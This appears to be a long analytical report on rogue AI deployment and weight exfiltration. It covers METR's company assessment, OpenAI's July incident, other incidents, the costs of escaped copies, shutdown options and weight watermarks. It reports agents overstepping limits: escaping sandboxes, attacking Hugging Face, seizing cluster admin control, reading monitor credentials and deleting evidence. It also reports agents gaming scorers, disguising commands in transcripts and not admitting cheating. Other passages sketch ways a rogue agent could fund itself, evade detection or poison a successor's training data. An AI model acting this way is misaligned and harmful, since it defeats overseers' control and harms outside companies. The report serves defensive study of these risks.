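Government bodies have begun to address these risks too. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing advanced AI, especially now that risks emerge during development. AISI plans to help companies develop better practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on them.

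### What confinement costs alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, often requires the access that these safeguards restrict. An agent may need to train several versions of a model to test whether a training method makes it more honest, or inspect a model's weights to find out why it sometimes deceives people. The agent may also need to run many small experiments, each depending on the results of the last.

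OpenAI's changes in August show that these restrictions can slow research substantially. OpenAI said its new security standards had required a lot of engineering work and caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and so were many Astra jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions had held up some of that work as well.

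Monitoring also takes computing power away from research. OpenAI estimated that its monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they covered, although this varied a lot between jobs. At that rate, monitors would use about 17,000 hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour budget, leaving about 83,000 for the agents.

False alarms interrupt research too. If a monitor pauses an agent at night, the agent might do nothing until someone arrives in the morning. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor for long sessions cautious, and later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

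Approvals could be an even larger burden if a person has to check every experiment. Suppose a company's agents run 200 experiments a day that need sensitive weights, and a careful review takes five minutes. The reviews would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. The company could approve whole projects instead, but each agent would then have access to the weights for longer and be freer in how it used them.

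A company that accepts these drawbacks may also fall behind its competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

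Looser confinement would let alignment research move faster, but the company would have less reason to trust the results. For example, an agent might report that a new training method stops models from deceiving people. If the agent was secretly working against the company, using the method might only teach the company's next model to hide its deception better. An agent that could run unmonitored copies of itself would have more chances to test and refine such a plan.

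A confined agent can still sabotage its research while every safeguard is working, so the company has to check important findings, for example by having people or a different model repeat the experiments. Confinement makes this checking easier. If every action passes through a monitored system and the company keeps records that the agent cannot edit, reviewers can see how the agent got its result and which experiments it left out of its report.

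The company can reduce the burden of these controls by applying the strictest ones only to experiments on the weights of its best model. But those experiments may be some of the most valuable for making the next model safe, because findings from small models don't always hold for larger ones.

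## What assessments and incidents have shown

In early 2026, METR examined whether agents working inside four leading AI companies could already start a rogue deployment, and concluded that they plausibly could, on a small scale. In July, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment, attacked another company and took control of part of OpenAI's own research cluster. No model is publicly confirmed to have run an independent copy of itself or taken its weights out of a developer's systems, but the July events included several of the steps each route requires.

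### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). Each also supplied private information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

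Outside evaluators usually test one model around the time of its release. METR instead assessed whole companies over a fixed period and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. This approach suits the risk of rogue deployment better, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the companies' safeguards).

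METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents to judge what agents had the means to do. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws or recreating a complex program without seeing its source code, as long as progress was easy to check. Agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. An agent needs those skills more to keep a copy hidden than to launch it.

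To assess motive, METR collected incidents from the companies' public reports and private disclosures, and added cases of cheating from its own tests. It compared them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and what the agent had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or make it look finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

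As for opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behavior, though the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing what 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls an "evil Claude" and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because their written planning would reveal the attempt.

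METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. These conclusions concern what agents could have done, not how many rogue deployments occurred. METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

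METR disclosed several limits of the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also remove or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. Readers can therefore trust the overall conclusion more than any impression of how the four companies compare.

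### Tests of self-replication

METR's assessment mostly concerns the internal route. For the external route, AISI has tested whether models can carry out tasks involved in self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights to a new machine. In these controlled tests, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

This is fast progress, but the tests are better evidence of what an agent could do once it had the weights and an outside machine to put them on than of whether a developer's security would stop it first. A 60% success rate in the tests therefore does not mean a 60% chance of escape.

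### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag," a string of data that proves they succeeded. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

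The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training started leaving one another notes on this server in May and had used it to reach the internet by May 26. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the server, and on July 4 their activity brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

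*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them together with security flaws in the company's systems. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

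OpenAI (2026) gave an incomplete explanation of the agents' motive in its first disclosure, on July 21, saying that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

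Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This fits METR's finding about hard tasks and Anthropic's expectation that escape attempts would most likely be extreme workarounds.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes behavior that goes beyond METR's findings on motive. Agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. They did this to help the group cheat on a test, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests they wanted lasting power. But an agent planning a rogue deployment would want many of the same resources.

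Agents also influenced one another. One recognized that it should not attack a real company and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a lot to the behavior. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording encouraged the behavior.

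### Was the attack a rogue deployment?

The attack is best classified as a sandbox escape followed by an intrusion into another company. OpenAI launched the agents itself, and the evaluation kept calling the models as designed. The agents' commands reached machines at Hugging Face and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, but no account of the attack describes a model running on those machines.

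The agents did leave a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. It let them control the servers remotely, but it could not make decisions without them. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. A rogue copy with its own loop would not have depended on OpenAI's evaluation to keep running.

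The models ran almost unwatched because OpenAI had not turned on the monitors that read models' reasoning for these evaluations. It did keep records, so investigators could later read roughly 1,300 transcripts. The incident was not a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's architectural test, because the agents had not built a new system. METR's definition comes closer to covering it, because OpenAI knew the agents were running but did not know that hundreds of them were working together for a purpose nobody had approved.

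The agents also completed some steps of weight exfiltration, though no one has reported that they took any weights. They opened connections to the internet, stored files in an outside account, and ran code on other companies' machines. They had not shown that they could move a file as large as a frontier model. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives was 731 MB, less than a five-thousandth of 4 TB, and it went into OpenAI's environment rather than out of it.

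### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier, as its own timeline shows:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the message board was |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
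| July 5 | Responders investigating the server outage found an unauthorized user and signs of administrator-level control | Rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack the next day |

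OpenAI therefore learned about a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible. New activity inside OpenAI's network triggered the July 19 alert. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to link its agents to the attack, although Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's package server while investigating.

The timeline qualifies METR's conclusion that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. OpenAI's staff investigated twice before the attack and found serious signs of trouble both times, but did not realize that agents were coordinating. Once they knew what to look for, they identified the culprits in about a day. An investigation is much less useful if the company treats each sign as a separate technical fault.

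OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

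### Inside OpenAI's own cluster

The events of July 19 came closer to a rogue internal deployment than the attack on Hugging Face did. Agents in one sandbox used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of the host machine, then moved to other systems. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to create a new administrator credential, which restored access that other agents had gained days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model in the separate run came from the same family as Astra.

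The agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster that ran virtual machines for OpenAI's models. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a storage service. These included credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them. They also started their own programs on the cluster and later deleted some of the evidence.

OpenAI's timeline puts the first alert from its security tool at 12:03. The agents took the most serious steps after that, reading the secrets at 14:43, taking control of the underlying machine at 15:59, and starting a program with special privileges at 16:35. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Shlegeris's example of a dangerous rogue deployment would need only one hour.

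The agents took the first step of the internal route when they started unauthorized programs on the company's cluster. For a rogue deployment, they would also have needed a model to direct those programs. OpenAI describes the agents using the programs to get deeper into the cluster, but doesn't describe them running a model. The cluster hosted the machines that ran the agents' code, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it also had the processors needed to run a large model.

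Earlier in July, agents had also tried to get their code into another machine by replacing a trusted software package on the package server with their own version. A test machine that started from this version would have run their code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The attempt resembles the form of rogue internal deployment in which an agent compromises a shared service, although these agents were only trying to complete their test.

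In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster. The shutdown is consistent with METR's view that a company could shut down a rogue deployment if it made doing so a high priority. The earlier cleanup, on July 5 and 6, had kept the agents off the internet for only about two days, because OpenAI had not yet recognized what they were doing.

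OpenAI also had some difficulty keeping track of its own models. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another version of the model and shut that down too. OpenAI describes it as a low-traffic checkpoint and does not suggest that agents had started it. Still, a company that needs several extra days to find a copy of a model it is trying to turn off might easily overlook a small one that somebody has hidden.

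### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

After the attack, the blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to provide enough evidence to convince independent experts that no copy of the model had escaped. The writer did not think an escape was very likely, but held that the public should not have to assume the weights were safe when OpenAI had failed to notice its agents' activity for days. The post said the same evidence should be required after every sandbox escape.

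OpenAI's main accounts of the incident describe what it did with the research model's weights afterward, but do not directly state whether the agents could have read the weights or whether any data from them left the network. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. OpenAI's technical report adds that staff locked down the weights by July 23, moved them to restricted storage and removed copies from their original research locations.

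There are good reasons to think the agents did not exfiltrate the weights. Their code ran on different machines from the inference servers, so breaking out of a sandbox did not by itself give them access to the weights. In the transcripts and messages that investigators have described, the agents focused on the test and its scorer. OpenAI's detailed list of the agents' actions also includes many that embarrass the company, but does not include taking weights.

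The size of the file would have been another obstacle. Agents had internet access from July 8 until July 20, when OpenAI cut off outbound traffic from the affected environment. If the weights took up 4 TB, the agents would have had to move more than 300 GB a day through improvised connections to send out the whole file in those 12 days. Even if they had first compressed the weights by a factor of 16, they would have needed to move about 20 GB a day. OpenAI has not published how much data left its network, but an average well below 20 GB a day would be strong evidence that the agents did not send out the full weights.

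Some questions remain open, however. The 956 secrets may have given access to other systems, and OpenAI has named only some of what they opened. It kept copies of the weights in research locations but has not said how well it had separated those from the cluster the agents controlled. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not answer these questions, because it covered events only up to July 13 and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, but it has not published a separate report from them.

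Reports disagree somewhat about how far investigators can trust the records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different kinds of tampering or different sets of logs, but neither report explains the difference. Network records from a system the agents never reached would be better evidence than the agents' own transcripts.

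Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues said they noted in the text any removals that were important to their conclusions.

An agent could also have left the weights in place and run a loop on an outside machine, using stolen credentials to query OpenAI's own inference service. OpenAI does not report that this happened. A loop that used the research model would have lost access by July 25, when OpenAI stopped all use of that model, but one that used GPT-5.6 Sol could have continued for as long as its credentials worked.

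Based on the public evidence, the agents probably did not exfiltrate weights. But OpenAI could give a much firmer answer by stating whether any of the stolen credentials gave access to weights and how much data left the affected systems.

### Other cases

In July, Anthropic disclosed three website hacks by agents whose sandbox was already open to the internet, so they had less need to escape than OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic's agents took their instructions from models running on the company's normal systems. Reviewing old tests, as Anthropic did, can uncover an incident months later, when it is too late to stop it.

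OpenAI had another incident on September 20, while it was operating under much stricter rules. An agent in a training run got around a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. This was also a sandbox escape, but it met one requirement of the mixed form of rogue deployment, in which a program inside the company gets its answers from an outside service.

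The case most like theft of computing power comes from Alibaba, where researchers reported that an agent in training had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. They said they investigated after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. The agent used the developer's processors for work nobody had authorized, as a rogue internal deployment must. But the incident was not a rogue deployment under any of the definitions, because a mining program is not an AI model. If the agent had instead run a model that sent nothing over the network, the firewall might not have flagged it.

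Smaller companies have seen similar behavior. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems, once forgot to switch on its safeguards during a lab test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts.

These cases all happened under particular conditions, but the tendency behind them is common. Axios also reports that every model AISI tested on its hacking evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking an action that was forbidden or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterward, the models often didn't admit it. Most cheating has nothing to do with escape, but a company that runs thousands of agents a day should expect some of them to test the boundaries of their sandboxes.

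The table classifies the main cases. None of them is known to have involved weights leaving the developer's systems.

| Case | What the agents reached | How it came to light | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 8–13 | The internet, Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later identified its agents | Sandbox escape and attack on outsiders |
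| OpenAI, July 19 | Administrator control of a research cluster | A security alert at OpenAI | Sandbox escape that reached the first step of the internal route |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Three outside websites | A review of past evaluations | Attack on outsiders from a sandbox left open |
| OpenAI, September 20 | An outside chatbot | OpenAI disclosed it | Sandbox escape |
| Alibaba | Processors on training servers | Firewall alerts | Unauthorized computing, but no rogue model |

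The list probably overrepresents attacks on outsiders. Hugging Face had its own security team and reasons to investigate and announce what had happened. A rogue internal deployment might have no outside victim, so the public would learn of it only if the developer found it and chose to disclose it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weaker evidence that small rogue deployments are rare than it would be if every developer monitored all its internal agents and reported what it found.

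## What each route gives an agent, and how each can be ended

What an agent could do after completing either route would depend on its computing power and how long it could keep running. It would have much better resources inside the company but would be much harder to stop outside it.

### Hardware for one copy

A large model runs well only if its weights fit in its GPUs' memory. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how many GPUs one copy of their best model needs, but we can estimate it roughly from open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of these, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 0.9 TB. One copy runs on a single machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models.

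Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 TB. The cloud company Lambda runs one copy across 16 GPUs in the same cluster so that the model answers quickly. An escaped agent could not get the same speed by hacking ordinary computers in different places and linking them over the internet. A 4 TB model would need at least 14 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each to hold its weights, and more to hold the text it was working on.

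One copy of a model can do the work of many agents. vLLM's guide configures a single eight-GPU copy of the DeepSeek model to handle up to 512 requests at once, though the copy would handle fewer if each request included a long history.

One agent can also work fast. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports speeds of up to 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GPUs. At that speed, an agent could write about 1.3 million tokens in an hour, enough for 3,000 consecutive actions of more than 400 tokens each if the commands themselves took no time. Shlegeris's example of a dangerous one-hour deployment therefore looks feasible on current hardware.

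### What stolen processors are worth

Suppose a rogue internal deployment controls 1,000 GPUs, or 1% of a cluster of 100,000. An agent outside the company would pay $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year, to rent that many at $2.50 per GPU per hour.

Actual prices were somewhat higher in October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $66,000 or $85,000 a day. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists $3.68 an hour for the newer B200. At that price, running a single copy of a model on eight GPUs would cost about $700 a day.

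SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives a cost of $0.30 per million tokens in a test where the model read about 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. At that cost and ratio, $60,000 a day would buy 200 billion tokens, about 22 billion of them written by the model. An agent writing nonstop at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so the money would support roughly 5,000 agents. This is a rough figure, because a developer's best model may cost more to run and research agents often have to read much more text.

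An outside agent might not find that many GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis' price history shows that H100s without a long-term contract were sold out from February to April 2026, and longer contracts typically require a 25% prepayment. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to a surge in demand, partly from AI companies that had just raised money. Rental prices for newer GPUs have also risen since January, by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

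The agent would also need an income. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that funds itself with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. They also describe an experiment, called CRUX, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one unnecessary human intervention. The agent reorganized its own work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten, but it also made up a phone number when it should have asked for a real one. The experiment suggests that an agent could handle much of the routine work of running a small business, but publishing one app falls far short of showing that it could earn $700 every day.

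An escaped agent would therefore probably start with a few copies, unless it could steal processors or a person paid for them. A rogue internal deployment doesn't have to rent processors, but its size is limited by how much processor time it can use before somebody notices.

### Code, data and the next model

An agent inside the company may also be able to read training code, unpublished research and the data for the next model. It could use these to improve itself, or to study the monitors meant to detect it.

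An outside copy has only what it took, so it would fall behind newer models. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of software task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months. Newer measurements suggest the doubling is faster, but even at that pace, the best models a year after the theft would handle tasks more than three times as long as the best models could when it happened. The stolen model would be no less dangerous than before, but defenders would have better tools. It could keep up to some extent by paying for answers from newer commercial models under false names, though this would give their providers a chance to notice it.

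Inside the company, the agent might influence the newer models instead. It could add examples to the training data, change the program that awards points during reinforcement learning, or alter test results so that a flawed model appears safe. Suppose it adds a few thousand examples in which a model reviews code and ignores one kind of security flaw. If the company's checks miss them, the next model may learn to ignore that flaw too, even if the original agent is no longer running. The company would then run the new model on far more hardware than the agent could have stolen, and might use it to review the company's security software.

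It is hard to say how well this would work. A developer filters its data, mixes it with data from other sources, and trains and tests the model further. The agent would have to predict how these steps would alter the effect of its changes. A rogue deployment with spare processors could try the changes on small models first.

### Stopping an agent inside the company

As Redwood Research points out, a developer can reliably end a rogue internal deployment because it knows where the data center is and can shut it down or, if necessary, destroy it. It would normally try something less drastic first:

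| Action | What it stops | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End the job | One running copy | A program elsewhere may start another |
| Revoke credentials | New logins and jobs that depend on them | Interrupts legitimate work and misses accounts the agent created itself |
| Disconnect the cluster | Contact with the internet and other clusters | Interrupts other jobs, while the copy keeps running |
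| Power down the site | Everything running there | Stops all research and customer service at the site |

The order of these steps matters because another of the agent's programs could log in and start again if staff end the job while the credentials still work. If staff revoke only the credentials they know about, the agent may still have others. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts in July, which shows how quickly credentials can accumulate.

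Powering down a site with 100,000 GPUs wastes computing time worth $6 million a day, at $2.50 per GPU per hour. The company may also lose revenue from customers, unless another site can serve them. It can usually restart a training run from the last saved checkpoint, so it would lose the time the site was off and any progress since that save. Cutting the power also erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need to find out what the agent did.

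These costs are one reason the order may come late. An engineer who sees a strange alert at night has to weigh a possible rogue deployment against the large, certain loss from a shutdown, and most strange alerts have ordinary causes. The company may need to find someone with the authority to shut down the site. If it has several data centers, it also has to work out which ones the agent has reached.

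In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, complained that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The models had access for about 12 days, but a kill switch would have saved little of that time because OpenAI did not know it had a reason to use one. A kill switch shortens only the delay between the decision to shut a model down and the shutdown itself.

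Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building kill switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. METR thought the agents of early 2026 could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

### What could survive a shutdown

Cutting the power stops every program but leaves the files on the disks. The agent may have hidden a change in the company's code, scheduled a job for later, or added its own program to the standard image from which new machines start. Any of these could restart the rogue deployment when the company turns the machines back on.

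To recover, the company would have to rebuild its systems from copies older than the intrusion, replace every password and key the agent could have read, and review the code changes made since. This works only if the company knows when the intrusion began. Suppose an agent started a rogue deployment on March 1 and the company found it on June 1, but the earliest evidence dated from May 1. Engineers relying on that evidence might restore a backup from April, which would already contain the agent's changes.

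A successor model is the most expensive thing to replace. Training one in April and May on 50,000 GPUs would have taken about 73 million GPU-hours, worth more than $180 million at $2.50 an hour. The company would be strongly tempted to test the model for signs of sabotage and keep it if it passed. But the agent might have planted a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests could easily miss it.

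Records that agents cannot edit would make this decision much easier. If they showed which files it had opened and changed, the company might be able to prove that the agent never touched the training data. Without them, the company has to suspect everything the agent could have reached.

### Finding an escaped copy

Once a copy is running on outside hardware, the developer cannot shut it down directly and has to find the hardware and persuade whoever controls it to act. The developer would probably start with its own network records, which may show the address the weights were sent to. The company that hosts that address could suspend the machine, preserve its contents, and check who paid for it and what other machines the same customer rented. If the agent had already sent the weights on to another provider, the developer would have to start the search again there, possibly in a country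 whose courts or companies would not cooperate.

Bollinger and colleagues looked at what people outside AI companies could detect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence, which means investigation using public information. They then rated 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system was operating outside human control. Those most relevant to an escaped agent include:

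| Evidence | How feasible it is to collect | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that run models for customers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copying between servers | Low, but high if regulators have access to private data | High |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Habits in setting up servers, such as a preferred cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
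| Nonstop activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

They considered traffic to companies that run models the most reliable place to look, because a few cloud providers handle most advanced AI reasoning. This seems right for an agent that buys its answers from a commercial service. It is less helpful against an agent that has stolen its own weights, because that agent can run them without such a service. A cloud provider that rents it a machine with eight GPUs might find it hard to distinguish from any other customer running a large open-weight model.

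The provider might still notice stolen payment details or a sudden jump in spending. An agent on hardware that it or an accomplice controlled directly would leave fewer signs. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have less evidence as agents move from the cloud to local machines, and that much of the most useful evidence is in companies' private records. They conclude that public information is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They could not test their methods on real cases because nobody had confirmed one.

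An escaped agent would probably be easier to detect by its size than by its habits. A single copy costing $700 a day could easily pass for a small business, while an operation with 1,000 GPUs would have to pay providers $60,000 a day or steal that much computing time from someone who might notice. Searching the cloud could therefore keep an escaped agent small even if the search missed some copies.

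Investigators would also need to establish whose model it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. Bollinger and colleagues expect an agent's origin to be traceable soon after its escape, but harder to trace as the agent moves to its own infrastructure.

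### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can make attribution easier by hiding a signature, called a forensic watermark, in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested a 128-bit watermark, which is long enough to record when the developer made that copy of the weights and which data center or server it was for. A developer that marked every copy differently could tell which server a stolen file came from.

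The method stores the message by slightly raising or lowering many weights chosen at random within one layer of the model. The size of each change is:

*change to each weight = 6 × standard deviation of the layer's weights ÷ √(number of weights used)*

If the developer used a million weights, each would move by only 0.6% of the layer's standard deviation, which is too little for anyone to detect in a single weight. But the developer knows which weights it changed, and when it combines them, their ordinary variation largely cancels out while the small changes add up. An error-correcting code lets it recover the message even if some bits have flipped.

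A thief might fine-tune the stolen model, which alters its weights. The researchers therefore calculated which way further training would tend to push the layer's weights and chose a pattern of changes that did not lie in that direction. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

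These are good results for a measure that needs so few resources, but the test was an easy one. The researchers marked a single layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The fine-tuning was also far milder than in the same paper's compression tests, where they retrained a small model on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as much text. They did not compress the watermarked model, so the test does not show that the mark would survive the kind of theft that worries them most.

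Investigators also need a copy of the weights to read this watermark, such as a file on a server they have seized. They can't detect it just by exchanging messages with an escaped agent.

### Why nobody can recall a copied file

A developer could hardly ever prove that every stolen copy of its model was gone, though it might reasonably conclude that none was running. A watermark can identify a stolen file and a cloud provider can delete one, but neither affects the other copies. Investigators who shut down nine servers may not know whether there was a tenth. A copy on an unplugged drive uses no processors, sends no traffic and costs almost nothing to keep. Someone could start it again years later, when suitable hardware may be cheaper and fewer people may be looking for it.

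*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examined three far more drastic proposals for stopping an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe: detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialized AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found none of them reliable and warned that the damage could be catastrophic, including a risk of nuclear retaliation. Even a complete internet shutdown would only cut the running copies off from one another, and the weights would remain on every drive that stored them.

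## Why analysts give the internal route so much weight

A developer can cut the power to its own data center, but it can't recall a file from a stranger's computer. That seems to make weight exfiltration the worse outcome, yet some researchers think developers should worry more about rogue internal deployment. Their argument is easier to test if we divide the expected harm from each route into three factors:

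*expected harm = chance it starts × chance it lasts × harm if it lasts*

A route starts when an unsupervised copy of the model begins to run, and it lasts if the copy runs long enough to do serious damage. Suppose a rogue internal deployment is 20 times as likely to start as an escape with stolen weights, but a tenth as likely to last and half as harmful if it does. The two routes would then be equally dangerous, because 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. Nobody has measured the real ratios, so analysts mostly dispute whether each consideration raises or lowers them.

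### Leike's concern about self-exfiltration

In 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that the external route was worth worrying about. Researchers had recently begun testing models for dangerous capabilities such as replicating themselves, exploiting security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. Leike added a model's ability to steal its own weights to this list.

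*Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes Leike's rule of thumb for the near future, that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. If it is running on someone else's, the developer can contact the owner, who may not reply or cooperate. Leike thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and very hard to track down. Of the three factors, he worried mostly about how long an escape would last.

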